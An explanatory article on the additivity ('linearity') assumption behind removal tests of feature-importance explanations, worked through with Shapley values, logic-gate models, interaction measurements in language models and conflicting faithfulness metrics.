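# The linearity assumption behind feature-importance faithfulness metrics and when it breaks

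## What removal tests measure and what they assume

A feature-importance explanation scores each part of a machine-learning model's input by how much it contributed to a particular output. Researchers and auditors commonly check these explanations by removing the highest-scoring parts, running the model again and measuring how far the output falls. They treat a large fall as evidence for the explanation. This interpretation relies on the linearity assumption that some parts of the input matter more than others and that each part contributes independently. Neural network training does not enforce this. Where the assumption fails, a poor test result may reflect how the model combines its inputs, and the explanation may be no worse than any other set of scores.

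### The parts of a removal test

A model that reads film reviews might return a score of 0.8 for the two-word review "not bad", where the score is the probability that the review is positive. The two words are the features. A feature is any part of the input that we score and remove as a unit, such as a word, an image patch or a column of a table. An attribution is a list with one number per feature, here perhaps 0.3 for "not" and 0 for "bad". A heatmap shows an attribution as colours over the text or image.

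Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so removing a feature usually means replacing its value with a stand-in. The stand-in values for all the features together make up the baseline. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) traces the need for a baseline to the way people assign blame, which is to compare what happened with what would have happened without the suspected cause. It suggests an all-black picture as the baseline for image models and a word vector of zeros for text. Other choices are also widely used. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. Some insert neutral values, some average over many possible values, and some train a separate model for every subset of features.

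Write v(S) for the model's score when only the features in the set S keep their real values and the rest take the baseline. With "not" as feature 1 and "bad" as feature 2, there are four scores to collect. Suppose they come out like this:

| Words kept | Notation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "bad" | v(12) | 0.8 |
| "not" | v(1) | 0.4 |
| "bad" | v(2) | 0.1 |
| neither | v(none) | 0.5 |

Every removal test, however elaborate, works from scores of this kind.

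### Faithful and convincing explanations

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation represents what the model does. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) ties it to the model's behaviour on one particular input. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people, and an explanation can have either quality without the other. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows a heatmap that highlights all of a handwritten 3, which looks sensible but doesn't show what separates the digit from an 8 or a 9. A heatmap that marks the empty space on the digit's left side looks stranger but explains more, because the missing strokes rule out the other digits.

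Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst case. Faithfulness matters similarly for American lenders, who must send applicants a notice of the principal reasons when they refuse a loan. Shanklin and colleagues read the rules as requiring those reasons to reflect the actual basis of the decision.

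Testing whether people work better with the explanations doesn't show that the explanations are faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would soon learn to trust answers with highlighted content words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

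### Why researchers turned to erasure

Plausibility can be measured by comparing a model's highlights with human ones. For *ERASER*, DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019) assembled seven text datasets in which annotators had marked the passages that support the right answer. They say that agreement with these annotations does not establish what the model relied on, and they call measuring faithfulness an open question.

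There is no answer key for judging whether an explanation is faithful to a model trained on ordinary data. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to mark the correct explanation, they would not need one. They also rule out scoring explanations against correct labels, since an explanation of a wrong prediction should be just as open to testing as an explanation of a right one. Testers can instead plant a rule, so that they know in advance which words should matter. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) includes a benchmark of this sort and measures agreement with human highlights separately from faithfulness.

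Erasure works with any model, since it only requires changing the input and running the model again. It began as a way of producing explanations. Two methods from 2008 defined a feature's contribution as the model's prediction minus its average prediction when that feature's value varies. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, objected that this fails when features are redundant. For the expression "1 OR 1", it declares both inputs irrelevant. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased one word at a time from the input to sentiment classifiers and scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some scores were negative. For example, removing "revelatory" from a negative review that called a film "flat, but with a revelatory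 performance" made the model assign a higher likelihood to the correct label. The same paper criticises earlier gradient-based work for the "overly strong assumption" that a model's score is a linear combination of its inputs, which was named the linearity assumption four years later.

Researchers also used erasure to test heatmaps. Bach and colleagues flipped single pixels in images whose pixels take only two values. Samek and colleagues extended this to colour images and whole regions, as a general and objective way to judge heatmaps. They ranked the regions of each image by heatmap value, then replaced 9-by-9-pixel blocks with random pixels, starting with the top-ranked block and running the classifier after each replacement. They replaced 100 blocks, or 15.7% of the image, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the classifier's score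 back through the network while keeping its total constant, produced the steepest falls in that score on all three collections. Gradient-based heatmaps did worse than a random ordering of the blocks on one collection.

In *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP*, Arras, Horn and colleagues (2016) applied the procedure to text. Their network sorted newsgroup posts into twenty topics, and they deleted words by setting their vectors to zero. On correctly classified posts, deleting the most relevant words first lowered accuracy, and relevance propagation again produced a larger drop than gradients. On misclassified posts, they started with the words that had the lowest relevance for the true topic, and accuracy rose.

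One can also run the test in reverse, removing the features the heatmap marks as unimportant and expecting the output to stay the same. DeYoung and colleagues defined a measure for each version of the test on text. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the score when the top-ranked features are removed, and sufficiency is the fall when only those features are kept.

Sundararajan and colleagues objected that an image with scrambled pixels is unlike the network's training data, so the score may drop for that reason alone. They reported that no empirical test they could think of could distinguish a bad attribution from a badly behaved model or a side effect of altering the image. They added parenthetically that this is less of a concern for linear and logistic models, which are too simple for removing a feature to cause "strange interactions".

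### Jacovi and Goldberg's three assumptions

By 2020 researchers had proposed many tests of faithfulness but had not agreed on a definition. Jacovi and Goldberg surveyed the tests used on language models and grouped them by the assumptions they rely on.

The *model assumption* is that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Under this assumption, an explanation method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. Researchers have challenged particular methods by training a second model to mimic the first and showing that the method explains the two differently.

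The *prediction assumption* is that a single model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. An explanation method therefore fails if it gives very different explanations for nearly identical inputs and outputs. Tests of an explanation's robustness to small input changes rely on this assumption.

The *linearity assumption*, which underlies erasure, is that certain parts of the input matter more to the model's reasoning than others and that the contributions of different parts are independent of each other. Its corollary is only that heatmaps can be faithful "under certain circumstances", which the paper does not specify, whereas the other two assumptions give ways to show that a method is unfaithful. In a footnote, the paper notes that the linearity assumption has come under justified scrutiny and does "not necessarily endorse it". The paper includes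 the assumption because parts of the literature use it, so citing the paper as authority for the assumption misrepresents it.

They proposed measuring degrees of faithfulness instead of judging an explanation faithful or unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so it loses information and will be wrong on some input. Critics can therefore find a counterexample to any method, and they call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn". Faithfulness could instead be graded by model and task, since a method might work for film reviews and fail for question answering, or by region of the input space, down to single inputs.

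Responses to that call have been uneven. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) objects that the usual removal tests are not graded, because they either remove a word entirely or leave it intact. This objection is fair but narrower than the original request, which was to find out where an explanation can be trusted and how far. Later in 2020, Jacovi and Goldberg called the faithfulness requirement "vague and incomplete" in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*. Shanklin and colleagues have since shown that comprehensiveness, sufficiency and a third common measure can each rank the same two explanations in opposite orders.

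### The assumption in terms of v(S)

In symbols, the "independent contributions" half of the assumption is that the model is additive at the input in question. That means v(S) is a constant plus one fixed amount for each feature in S:

v(S) = c + (the sum of aᵢ over the features i in S)

The constant c is the score at the baseline, v(none). The other half of the assumption is that the amounts aᵢ differ, so that they can be ranked.

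If the equation holds, removal tests work as intended. Removing feature i lowers v(S) by aᵢ no matter which other features are present, and removing a group lowers it by the sum of the group's amounts. These amounts are then the one correct attribution, and it makes no difference whether the tester removes features from the top of the list or adds them to an empty input. Ten features have 1,024 subsets, each with its own v(S), and in an additive model ten attributions and a constant determine all of these values. If the model is not additive, no choice of ten attributions and a constant can reproduce them all.

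"Not bad" shows the failure. Starting from the baseline score of 0.5, adding "not" alone changes the score by −0.1, and adding "bad" alone changes it by −0.4. If the model were additive, both words together would bring it to 0. The actual score is 0.8. The difference is the interaction, that is, what is left of a joint effect once one has subtracted the separate effects:

v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(none) = 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.8

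Štrumbelj and Kononenko extend this subtraction to larger groups. The interaction among three features is the change in the score that all three cause together, minus their three separate effects and three pairwise interactions. A model is additive at an input exactly when interactions of every size are zero.

Papers differ on how much of this a heatmap assumes. *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations* (2024) states a strong version of the hypothesis behind erasure, that the change in output is proportional to the importance of the removed words. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) starts from a condition weaker than additivity. It says a single heatmap assumes that at least one ordering of the features holds at every cutoff, since otherwise one would need a different map for the best two features, the best three, and so on. The paper considers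 even this condition arguably unrealistic for many real models, so using rankings instead of amounts reduces the problem without removing it.

Additivity depends on the baseline as well as the model. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses the function x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1) to show how changing the baseline changes the attribution. With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0. The interaction is 1, so the function is not additive relative to this baseline, and the standard methods give each feature one half. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature already has its real value and the second accounts for the whole change, so the interaction is 0 and the function is additive.

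Whether a model is additive depends on the score as well as on the input and the baseline. Štrumbelj and Kononenko begin with Naive Bayes, a classifier that multiplies one factor per feature. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so with two classes the model is additive when the score is the log-odds, but generally not when it is the probability.

### The Shapley value

When there is an interaction, an attribution has to put it somewhere. The most common rule is the Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, where it divides a joint payoff among the players. One adds the features to the baseline one at a time, notes how much the score changes as each goes in, and averages over all possible orders. Two features have two orders, so for feature 1 the value is

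φ₁ = ½ [v(1) − v(none)] + ½ [v(12) − v(2)]

and for feature 2 one swaps the labels. Rearranged, this is the feature's separate effect plus half of the interaction. Štrumbelj and Kononenko proved the general version: splitting every interaction equally among the features involved in it gives exactly the Shapley value. In an additive model there is nothing to split, and φᵢ is simply aᵢ.

For "not bad", the formula gives −0.1 + 0.4 = 0.3 for "not" and −0.4 + 0.4 = 0 for "bad". The two values add up to 0.3, the full difference between the baseline score of 0.5 and the review's score of 0.8, as Shapley values always do. Yet deleting "bad", which has an attribution of zero, from the full review lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.4. Both results are correct, because the attribution averages the 0.4 decrease that "bad" causes when "not" is absent and the 0.4 increase it causes when "not" is present,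 while the deletion test measures only the increase.

### What "linear" does not mean here

The name "linearity assumption" can mislead because the assumption concerns additivity, and an additive model need not respond to any feature in a straight line. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, define an additive model in the standard way, as a sum of functions that each take one feature and may have any shape. For example, a medical risk score that adds a U-shaped term for body temperature to a term that jumps at age 65 is additive but far from linear. The product x₁·x₂ is not additive, even though it is a straight line in either input when the other is fixed. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) applies the same idea to one feature at a time. A model is additive in feature i if it equals a function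 of that feature plus a function of all the others, whatever the two functions look like.

The linearity assumption is different from the "linearity" axiom in attribution theory. As Sundararajan and colleagues state it, the axiom requires that if a model is a weighted sum of two others, its attributions are the same weighted sum of theirs. This constrains the explanation method and does not limit how a model may combine its features. The Shapley value satisfies the axiom for every model, including models that consist only of interactions. Proof that a method satisfies the axiom is therefore no evidence that the linearity assumption holds for a given model.

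Interaction, a property of the function that the model computes, is also easy to confuse with correlation, which is a property of the data. König and colleagues illustrate both with house prices. Longitude and latitude are not very informative separately, but together they identify a location, which is an interaction. Closeness to the ocean is informative by itself, but the coordinates can replace it because the inputs are dependent. Measures based only on predictive accuracy can miss the difference. In one of their constructed examples, the target is the sum of two uncorrelated features, while in the other the features are correlated and the target also has a product term. In both, each feature alone accounts for half of the target's variance and the two together account for all of it, because the effects of the interaction and the correlation cancel in the second example.

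Correlation in the data can create an interaction in v(S) when removing a feature means averaging over the values it tends to take given the features still present. Suppose the model is x₁ + x₂, the two features are exact copies of each other in the data with an average of zero, and the input is (1, 1). Knowing either feature then reveals the other, so v(1), v(2) and v(12) are all 2 while v(none) is 0, and the interaction is −2 even though the model is additive. Correlation cannot have this effect with a fixed baseline, because v(S) then depends only on the model, the input and the baseline values. In this example, a baseline of zero gives v(1) = 1, v(2) = 1, v(12) = 2 and v(none) = 0, so there is no interaction.

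## Working through additive, AND, OR and XOR models by hand

A model with two features has only four scores, one for each subset of features, so we can work out every removal by hand. In the input used here, both features are present (a = 1 and b = 1). The baseline is 0, so removing a feature sets it to 0. In the v(S) notation, a is feature 1 and b is feature 2. The additive model adds 0.5 to the score for each feature present. The other three models are logic gates. AND outputs 1 only when both features are present, OR only when at least one is, and XOR ("exclusive or") only when exactly one is.

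| Model | v(none) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | Drop, one removed | Drop, both removed | Interaction | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5a + 0.5b | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| a AND b | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| a OR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | (0.5, 0.5) |
| a XOR b | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −2 | (0, 0) |

A negative drop means the score rises. The two features are interchangeable in every model, so it doesn't matter which one the tester removes.

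### One attribution, three test results

The additive, AND and OR models all have the attribution (0.5, 0.5). In the additive model, each feature adds 0.5 whether it goes in first or second. In the AND model, the first feature to go in adds nothing and the second adds 1. In the OR model, the first adds 1 and the second adds nothing. Each feature goes first in one of the two orders, so its average contribution is 0.5 in all three models.

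Removing one feature from the full input measures only what that feature adds when every other feature is already present. This contribution is 0.5 in the additive model, 1 in the AND model and 0 in the OR model.

We can now score the attribution by the comprehensiveness and sufficiency of its top feature, which can be either feature because the two tie. Both tests end with a single feature in place, so in these models they return the same number: 0.5 for the additive model, 1 for AND and 0 for OR. Since comprehensiveness should be high and sufficiency low, (0.5, 0.5) gets the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency on the AND model, and the reverse on the OR model. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) reports the same opposition between four-feature models built from AND and OR gates.

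Any other explanation would have received the same scores, because the scores depend entirely on the gate. For the AND model, the attribution (1, 0) is wrong, since b matters exactly as much as a, yet it also scores 1 on both metrics.

A little algebra shows where the interaction goes. With two features and feature 1 on top, comprehensiveness is v(12) − v(2) and sufficiency is v(12) − v(1). Adding them gives

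comprehensiveness + sufficiency = [v(12) − v(none)] + interaction

In an additive model the interaction is zero, so the two metrics add up to a fixed total, and high comprehensiveness guarantees low sufficiency. A positive interaction raises their sum, which makes the explanation look better on comprehensiveness, worse on sufficiency, or both. A negative interaction does the opposite. In the review "not bad" from the previous section, the top word is "not". Its comprehensiveness is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 and its sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. They add up to 1.1, which is the 0.3 difference from the baseline plus the interaction of 0.8.

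With only two features, the metrics still agree on which should rank first, because putting "bad" on top would swap the two numbers and make both worse. With three features, the metrics can disagree. Suppose the score is 0.6 × (a AND b) + 0.4c, and all three features are present. The Shapley values are 0.3 for a, 0.3 for b and 0.4 for c, so c ranks first. Removing c lowers the score by 0.4, but removing a lowers it by 0.6, so an explanation with a on top does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only c lowers the score by 0.6, but keeping only a lowers it by 1, so an explanation with c on top does better on sufficiency.

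### A zero attribution for features that matter

XOR gives both features a Shapley value of 0. Adding the first feature raises the score from 0 to 1 and adding the second lowers it back to 0, so each feature's effect averages to 0 over the two orders. A model that always outputs 0 would have the same attribution. Removing one feature raises the XOR score to 1 but leaves the constant model at 0. Removing both features leaves both models at 0, so a tester who removes features only in pairs would conclude that the XOR model doesn't use either of them.

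This cancellation also affects methods other than the Shapley value. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) applied Integrated Gradients, which adds up a model's gradients along a straight path from the baseline to the input, to a neural network that represents XOR. With a baseline of zeros, both features received zero attribution whether they were both on or both off. Zeros are appropriate when both are off, because nothing differs from the baseline, but they hide two large effects when both are on. An interaction value for the pair distinguished the two inputs, because it was negative only when both features were on. Such values can themselves serve as explanations.

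### Products of many features

AND is the product of two features that are each 0 or 1. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) considers the product of any number of features with any values, f(x) = x₁ · x₂ · … · x_d. It shows that every feature can have the same Shapley value, f(x)/d, even when one is far larger than the others. If the features are 0.1, 2 and 50, the product is 10 and each feature gets 3.33.

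Their result holds when the features are statistically independent and each averages zero in the data. They define v(S) as the model's average output given the features in S. Because the features are independent, the average of their product is the product of their averages, so a single missing feature makes v(S) zero. It therefore stays at zero until the last feature is added, when it becomes f(x). Each of the d features comes last in 1/d of the orders, so each gets f(x)/d on average. Replacing missing features with zero gives the same result without any conditions on the data.

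When a model multiplies two features, the equal split generally disappears if the baseline isn't zero. For features with values 2 and 10, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each a Shapley value of 10. With a baseline of (1, 1), the model outputs 1 with both features removed, 2 with only the first present, 10 with only the second present, and 20 with both present, so the Shapley values are 5.5 and 13.5. Correlated features can also make the split unequal if removing a feature means averaging over its likely values given the other feature.

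For comparison, Kumar and colleagues work out the Shapley values for a linear model with independent features. Feature i gets βᵢ(xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), its coefficient times its difference from its average, so an unusual value gets more credit. They conclude that the Shapley value is conceptually limited for non-additive models.

The equal split is defensible as a measure of what happens when a feature is removed, because setting any one of the factors to zero makes the product zero. But the same attribution cannot also describe the effects of small changes, which differ between features. In the example, adding 0.1 to the first feature doubles the product, while adding 0.1 to the third raises it by only 0.02.

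But the defence doesn't help anyone using removal to compare explanations, because every ranking gets the same scores. With a zero baseline, comprehensiveness equals f(x) however many features the tester removes, and sufficiency equals f(x) unless the tester keeps them all. The linearity assumption includes the idea that some parts of the input matter more than others, but removing any factor of a product has the same effect.

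### Conjunction, redundancy and reversal in real inputs

The AND row describes pieces of evidence that count only together, as in questions that require several facts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method to search for interactions in inputs of around 1,000 features and applies it to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining information from several Wikipedia articles. In one example of 128 sentences, the most important three-way interaction linked the three sentences that human annotators had marked as containing the answer.

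Conjunctions can also explain a model's mistakes. Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the five people on the track, so there is no reason to pull the lever. Asked whether it was true that one should not pull it, the model wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. By Shapley value, the two occurrences of "trolley" contributed most to the error. The interaction search found a four-way effect among both occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", a combination typical of the original puzzle. Kang and colleagues suggest that the model may be overfitted to that puzzle, which would be hard to guess from a heatmap of single words.

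Trained models seldom match the AND row exactly. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) planted invented words in the Portuguese training data of an intent classifier. Two of the words determined an intent only when they appeared together. The classifier learned the rule, but each word alone still moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4 (multiplying the odds by about 11), compared with a joint effect of about 17 (multiplying them by roughly 24 million). Removing either word would remove nearly all of the evidence, as in the AND row, but the words' separate effects are not exactly zero.

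The OR row represents redundancy, where the same fact appears twice and either copy is enough. Redundancy is common in systems that retrieve documents for a language model to read before answering. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls it unrealistic to treat such documents as independent, because documents collected for one query tend to overlap. If two of them contain the answer, deleting either may leave the output unchanged, and an explanation that correctly credits both would get a poor comprehensiveness score on a removal test. Redundancy also occurs in images. When a model described a picture as a dog playing with a basketball, Kang and colleagues found negative interactions between different parts of the dog, indicating redundancy, and a positive interaction between the dog and the ball, indicating conjunction.

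A negative interaction does not always mean redundancy, because the meaning of the sign depends on the direction of the separate effects. Janizek and colleagues found positive interactions among several negative adjectives describing the same film. Each adjective lowers the score for positive sentiment, but by less when others have already lowered it, so the interaction is positive.

Even that is not enough when removal averages over possible values. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* gives an example with two features spread evenly between 0 and 1, each counting as "high" above 0.5. For an OR model with both features high, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.75 = −0.25. For an AND model where a is high and b is low, it is also −0.25, from 0 − 0.5 − 0 + 0.25. But a is redundant only in the OR model. In the AND model, the low value of b has switched it off, which the paper calls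 gating. The Shapley value of a doesn't distinguish the two cases either, since it is 0.125 in both. The separate effect of b does, because it is +0.25 in the OR model and −0.25 in the AND model. So one has to check whether the remaining features supply the effect that a has lost.

In an XOR model, one feature reverses the direction of another's effect. Negation is the usual example. In "not bad", the effect of "bad" on its own and its opposite effect with "not" cancel, as in the XOR row. The effects of "not" don't cancel, because it lowers the score by only 0.1 on its own and raises it by 0.7 when "bad" is present. An exact XOR is a limiting case, and a real negation will often leave one of the words with a nonzero attribution.

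The same words can interact differently in different models. Janizek and colleagues ran two sentiment classifiers on "this movie was not bad". DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, classified it as positive with 98.2% confidence, and the interaction between "not" and "bad" was positive. A smaller convolutional network trained from scratch classified it as negative with 97.6% confidence and showed mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". A tester who assumed that every model treats "not" as reversing "bad" would be wrong about the convolutional network.

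Much larger models also miss negations. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, found that recent language models repeated the original answer in 37% to 71% of cases, for example by answering "Madrid" when asked what is *not* the capital of Spain. In those cases, deleting "not" would leave the answer unchanged, so a low attribution for the word would be faithful, even if it looked odd to a reader.

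When models do process negation, the words often act as a unit. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou et al., 2026) reports two mechanisms inside Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. One suppresses concepts related to the negated phrase. The other, which was more prominent, builds a representation of the whole phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. Neither word would promote them alone, so this mechanism is a natural source of interaction between the two words.

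### Interactions measured in trained models

Examples like these show that interactions occur, but not how they are distributed over ordinary text. In *Using Shapley interactions to understand how models use structure*, Singhvi, Misra and colleagues (2025) measured interactions between pairs of tokens, the words or pieces of words that a language model processes. They used GPT-2, which predicts the next token, and BERT, which fills in a missing one, on Wikipedia text cut to 20 tokens. For each pair, they estimated the average interaction over different choices of which other tokens were present. The models output lists of numbers, so they took the overall size of the interaction across the list and divided it by the size of the output for the full text.

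Interactions weakened with distance in both models, whether the distance was between the two tokens or between the pair and the token being predicted. With both distances held fixed, the paper then tested whether grammar made a difference by correlating the size of the interaction with the number of grammatical links between the two tokens in the sentence's parse tree. In GPT-2, every statistically significant correlation was negative, between −0.05 and −0.09, meaning that grammatically closer tokens interacted more. In BERT, the correlations ranged from −0.09 to 0.04. A rank correlation of −0.09 accounts for less than 1% of the variation in ranks, so the effect of grammar in GPT-2 is consistent but very small, although the paper calls the relationship strong.

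Fixed phrases showed a clearer pattern. The study separated idioms such as "close call", where the words lose their usual meanings, from phrases such as "near miss", where they keep them. In both models, tokens within idioms interacted more than tokens within the other phrases, and both kinds interacted more than the average pair. Both kinds of phrase consist of words that often occur together, so Singhvi and colleagues attribute the difference to meaning. They found a similar effect of structure in a speech recognition model, where neighbouring stretches of sound interacted more across a consonant-vowel boundary than between two consonants. The surrounding consonants affect how a vowel sounds, so a model has to process them together.

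These measurements give the size of an interaction but not its sign, so they can't show which row of the table a phrase belongs to. The two halves of an idiom might interact because the model needs both to recognise it, or because either half is enough, and a removal test would give opposite results in these two cases.

*How do features act in an individual prediction?* does separate the patterns, in models trained on tabular data. It compares a feature's effect alone with its effect alongside the others, then labels the feature as standalone, amplified (the AND row), redundant (the OR row), gated or reversed. In a model of medical insurance charges, smoking had a large effect on its own, plus an interaction effect that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. The paper also compared pairs of features whose Shapley values had the same sign and were within 10% of each other, in models of insurance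 charges, wine quality, house prices and bicycle hire. In 45% to 57% of the pairs with confident labels, the two features had different labels.

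## Deciding which claim the test should check

On the AND model, the attribution (0.5, 0.5) had the best possible comprehensiveness and the worst possible sufficiency because the two metrics test different claims. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output depends on the top feature, and sufficiency tests whether that feature is enough to produce the output by itself. In an AND model, the output depends on each feature, but neither is enough by itself.

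The same attribution values can be read as predictions of how far the score will fall, as a ranking, or only as a way to pick out a few features. The values alone don't determine which of these claims to test. The tester has to decide that before choosing a metric, because otherwise the choice of metric will determine which claim is tested.

### Eight criteria in three families

Shanklin and colleagues put removal tests into a common form with three parts. The *comparison distribution* determines which altered copies of the input the tester runs and how much weight each copy gets. The *assessment rule* turns the model's scores on the original and on one altered copy into a mark for the explanation. The *aggregation rule* combines the marks into a single number, usually their average. With x′ for an altered copy, e for the explanation, and ν, ℓ and A for the three parts,

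faithfulness of e = A[ℓ(x′)], with x′ drawn from ν

Comprehensiveness removes the top-ranked features from one copy of the input and measures how much the model's score falls. AOPC also measures the fall in the score, but averages it over several copies, made by removing features one after another in ranked order.

To keep the parts separate, the tester must choose the altered copies without looking at the model's scores, the mark may depend on the model only through the two scores, and a better mark on one copy must never lower the total. A rewritten criterion must also rank every pair of explanations the same way the original does. Retraining tests fall outside the framework because they change the model as well as the input.

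Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight published criteria in this way and sort them into three families:

| Family | Criterion | Alteration | What earns a better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | Random changes to the input | A small squared gap between predicted and observed changes |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features, all the same size, replaced by the baseline | A high correlation between the sets' total attributions and the falls |
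| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | Named features removed | A large fall |
| Dependence | AOPC | Features removed in ranked order | A large average fall |
| Dependence | PGI (prediction gap on important features) | Noise added to top-ranked features | A large change in either direction |
| Retained support and invariance | Sufficiency | Everything except the named features removed | A small fall |
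| Retained support and invariance | Insertion AUC | Pixels restored to a blurred image in ranked order | A high average score |
| Retained support and invariance | PGU (prediction gap on unimportant features) | Noise added to all but the top-ranked features | A small change in either direction |

Correspondence criteria check whether the attributions predict score changes. Dependence criteria check whether the output needs the features the explanation names. The last family checks whether those features are enough, or whether the others can vary without changing the output.

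Criteria within a family can also conflict. Removing one feature from the XOR model raises the score by 1. Comprehensiveness is then −1, the worst possible result, while a measure that, like PGI, ignores direction is +1.

### One model, three rankings

Two criteria are *rank-non-equivalent* if, for some model and input, they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness are rank-non-equivalent to one another, using one small model with four features, all present, and a baseline of zeros. The model's score is 20 with every feature in place. Removing feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. Writing v(12) for the score when only features 1 and 2 are left, the relevant two-feature scores are v(12) = 1, v(34) = 6, v(23) = 7 and v(14) = 5.

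This example compares three explanations on three criteria. Infidelity here is the average squared difference between each feature's attribution and the drop in the model's output when only that feature is removed. The other two criteria use only each explanation's top two features.

| Explanation | Attribution | Top two | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
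|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (12, 3, 2, 1) | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B | (2, 4, 3, 1) | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C | (2, 1, 4, 3) | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

For B, the gaps are 10, 1, 1 and 0, so infidelity is (100 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 25.5. Keeping only features 2 and 3 leaves a score of 7, so sufficiency is 13. Each explanation ranks first on one criterion, and any two criteria rank at least one pair of explanations in opposite orders.

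The cause is an interaction between features 3 and 4. Removing feature 3 lowers the score by 2 and removing feature 4 lowers it by 1, but removing both lowers it by 19, because each can largely stand in for the other. Removing one feature at a time misses this interaction, so A scores well on infidelity for assigning both features low importance. The interaction doesn't involve negation, since adding a feature to this model never lowers the score.

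Suppose instead that the model were additive with the same four single-feature falls, so that the amounts are 12, 3, 2 and 1 and the constant is 2. Comprehensiveness for A, B and C becomes 15, 5 and 3, sufficiency becomes 3, 13 and 15, and infidelity doesn't change. A now scores best on all three metrics. The four amounts predict the effect of every removal, so the features with the largest amounts are both the ones the output depends on most and the ones that come closest to being enough on their own.

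Even when a model is additive, two metrics can rank a pair of attributions in opposite orders. In this additive model, the attribution (120, 30, 20, 10) orders the features correctly, but its values are ten times too large. The attribution (12, 2, 3, 1) is nearly right but swaps features 2 and 3. Infidelity ranks the second attribution higher, while comprehensiveness ranks the first higher, by 15 to 14. Additivity does guarantee that the correct attribution gets the top score whichever claim the tester chooses. When features interact, there may be no attribution that gets the top score for every claim.

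Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, prove a related result about three explanation methods, which agree when a model has no interactions between features. Partial dependence, which varies one feature and averages over the others, credits a feature with only its separate effect. The Shapley value adds an equal share of each interaction, and permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other examples, adds the whole interaction. With a baseline of zeros, the three methods therefore give each feature of the AND model 0, 0.5 and 1 respectively, and each feature of the OR model 1, 0.5 and 0.

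Laberge and colleagues conclude that these methods are trustworthy only when they agree, which seems too strict. The question "How much would the score fall without this feature?" has a definite answer for the AND model, which is 1, and someone who knows that this is their question can ignore the other two numbers.

### Two reasons for refusing a loan

Shanklin and colleagues test their framework on the notices that US lenders send when they refuse credit. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. The model scores each applicant by the predicted log-odds of default, so a higher score is worse. The procedure groups related features into factors, takes an approved applicant's profile as the baseline, and divides the difference between the rejected applicant's score and the baseline's among the factors by Shapley value. The notice names the factors with the largest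 shares.

Choosing reasons this way commits the lender to the claim that one form of faithfulness correlation tests. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two methods rank notices of the same length identically. The metric replaces groups of factors with the approved applicant's values, then correlates the fall in the score with the fraction of the notice's factors that are in the group. The correlation gives more weight to very small and very large groups. With four factors, the four single factors together get 4/11 of the weight, as do the four groups of three, and the six pairs together get 3/11.

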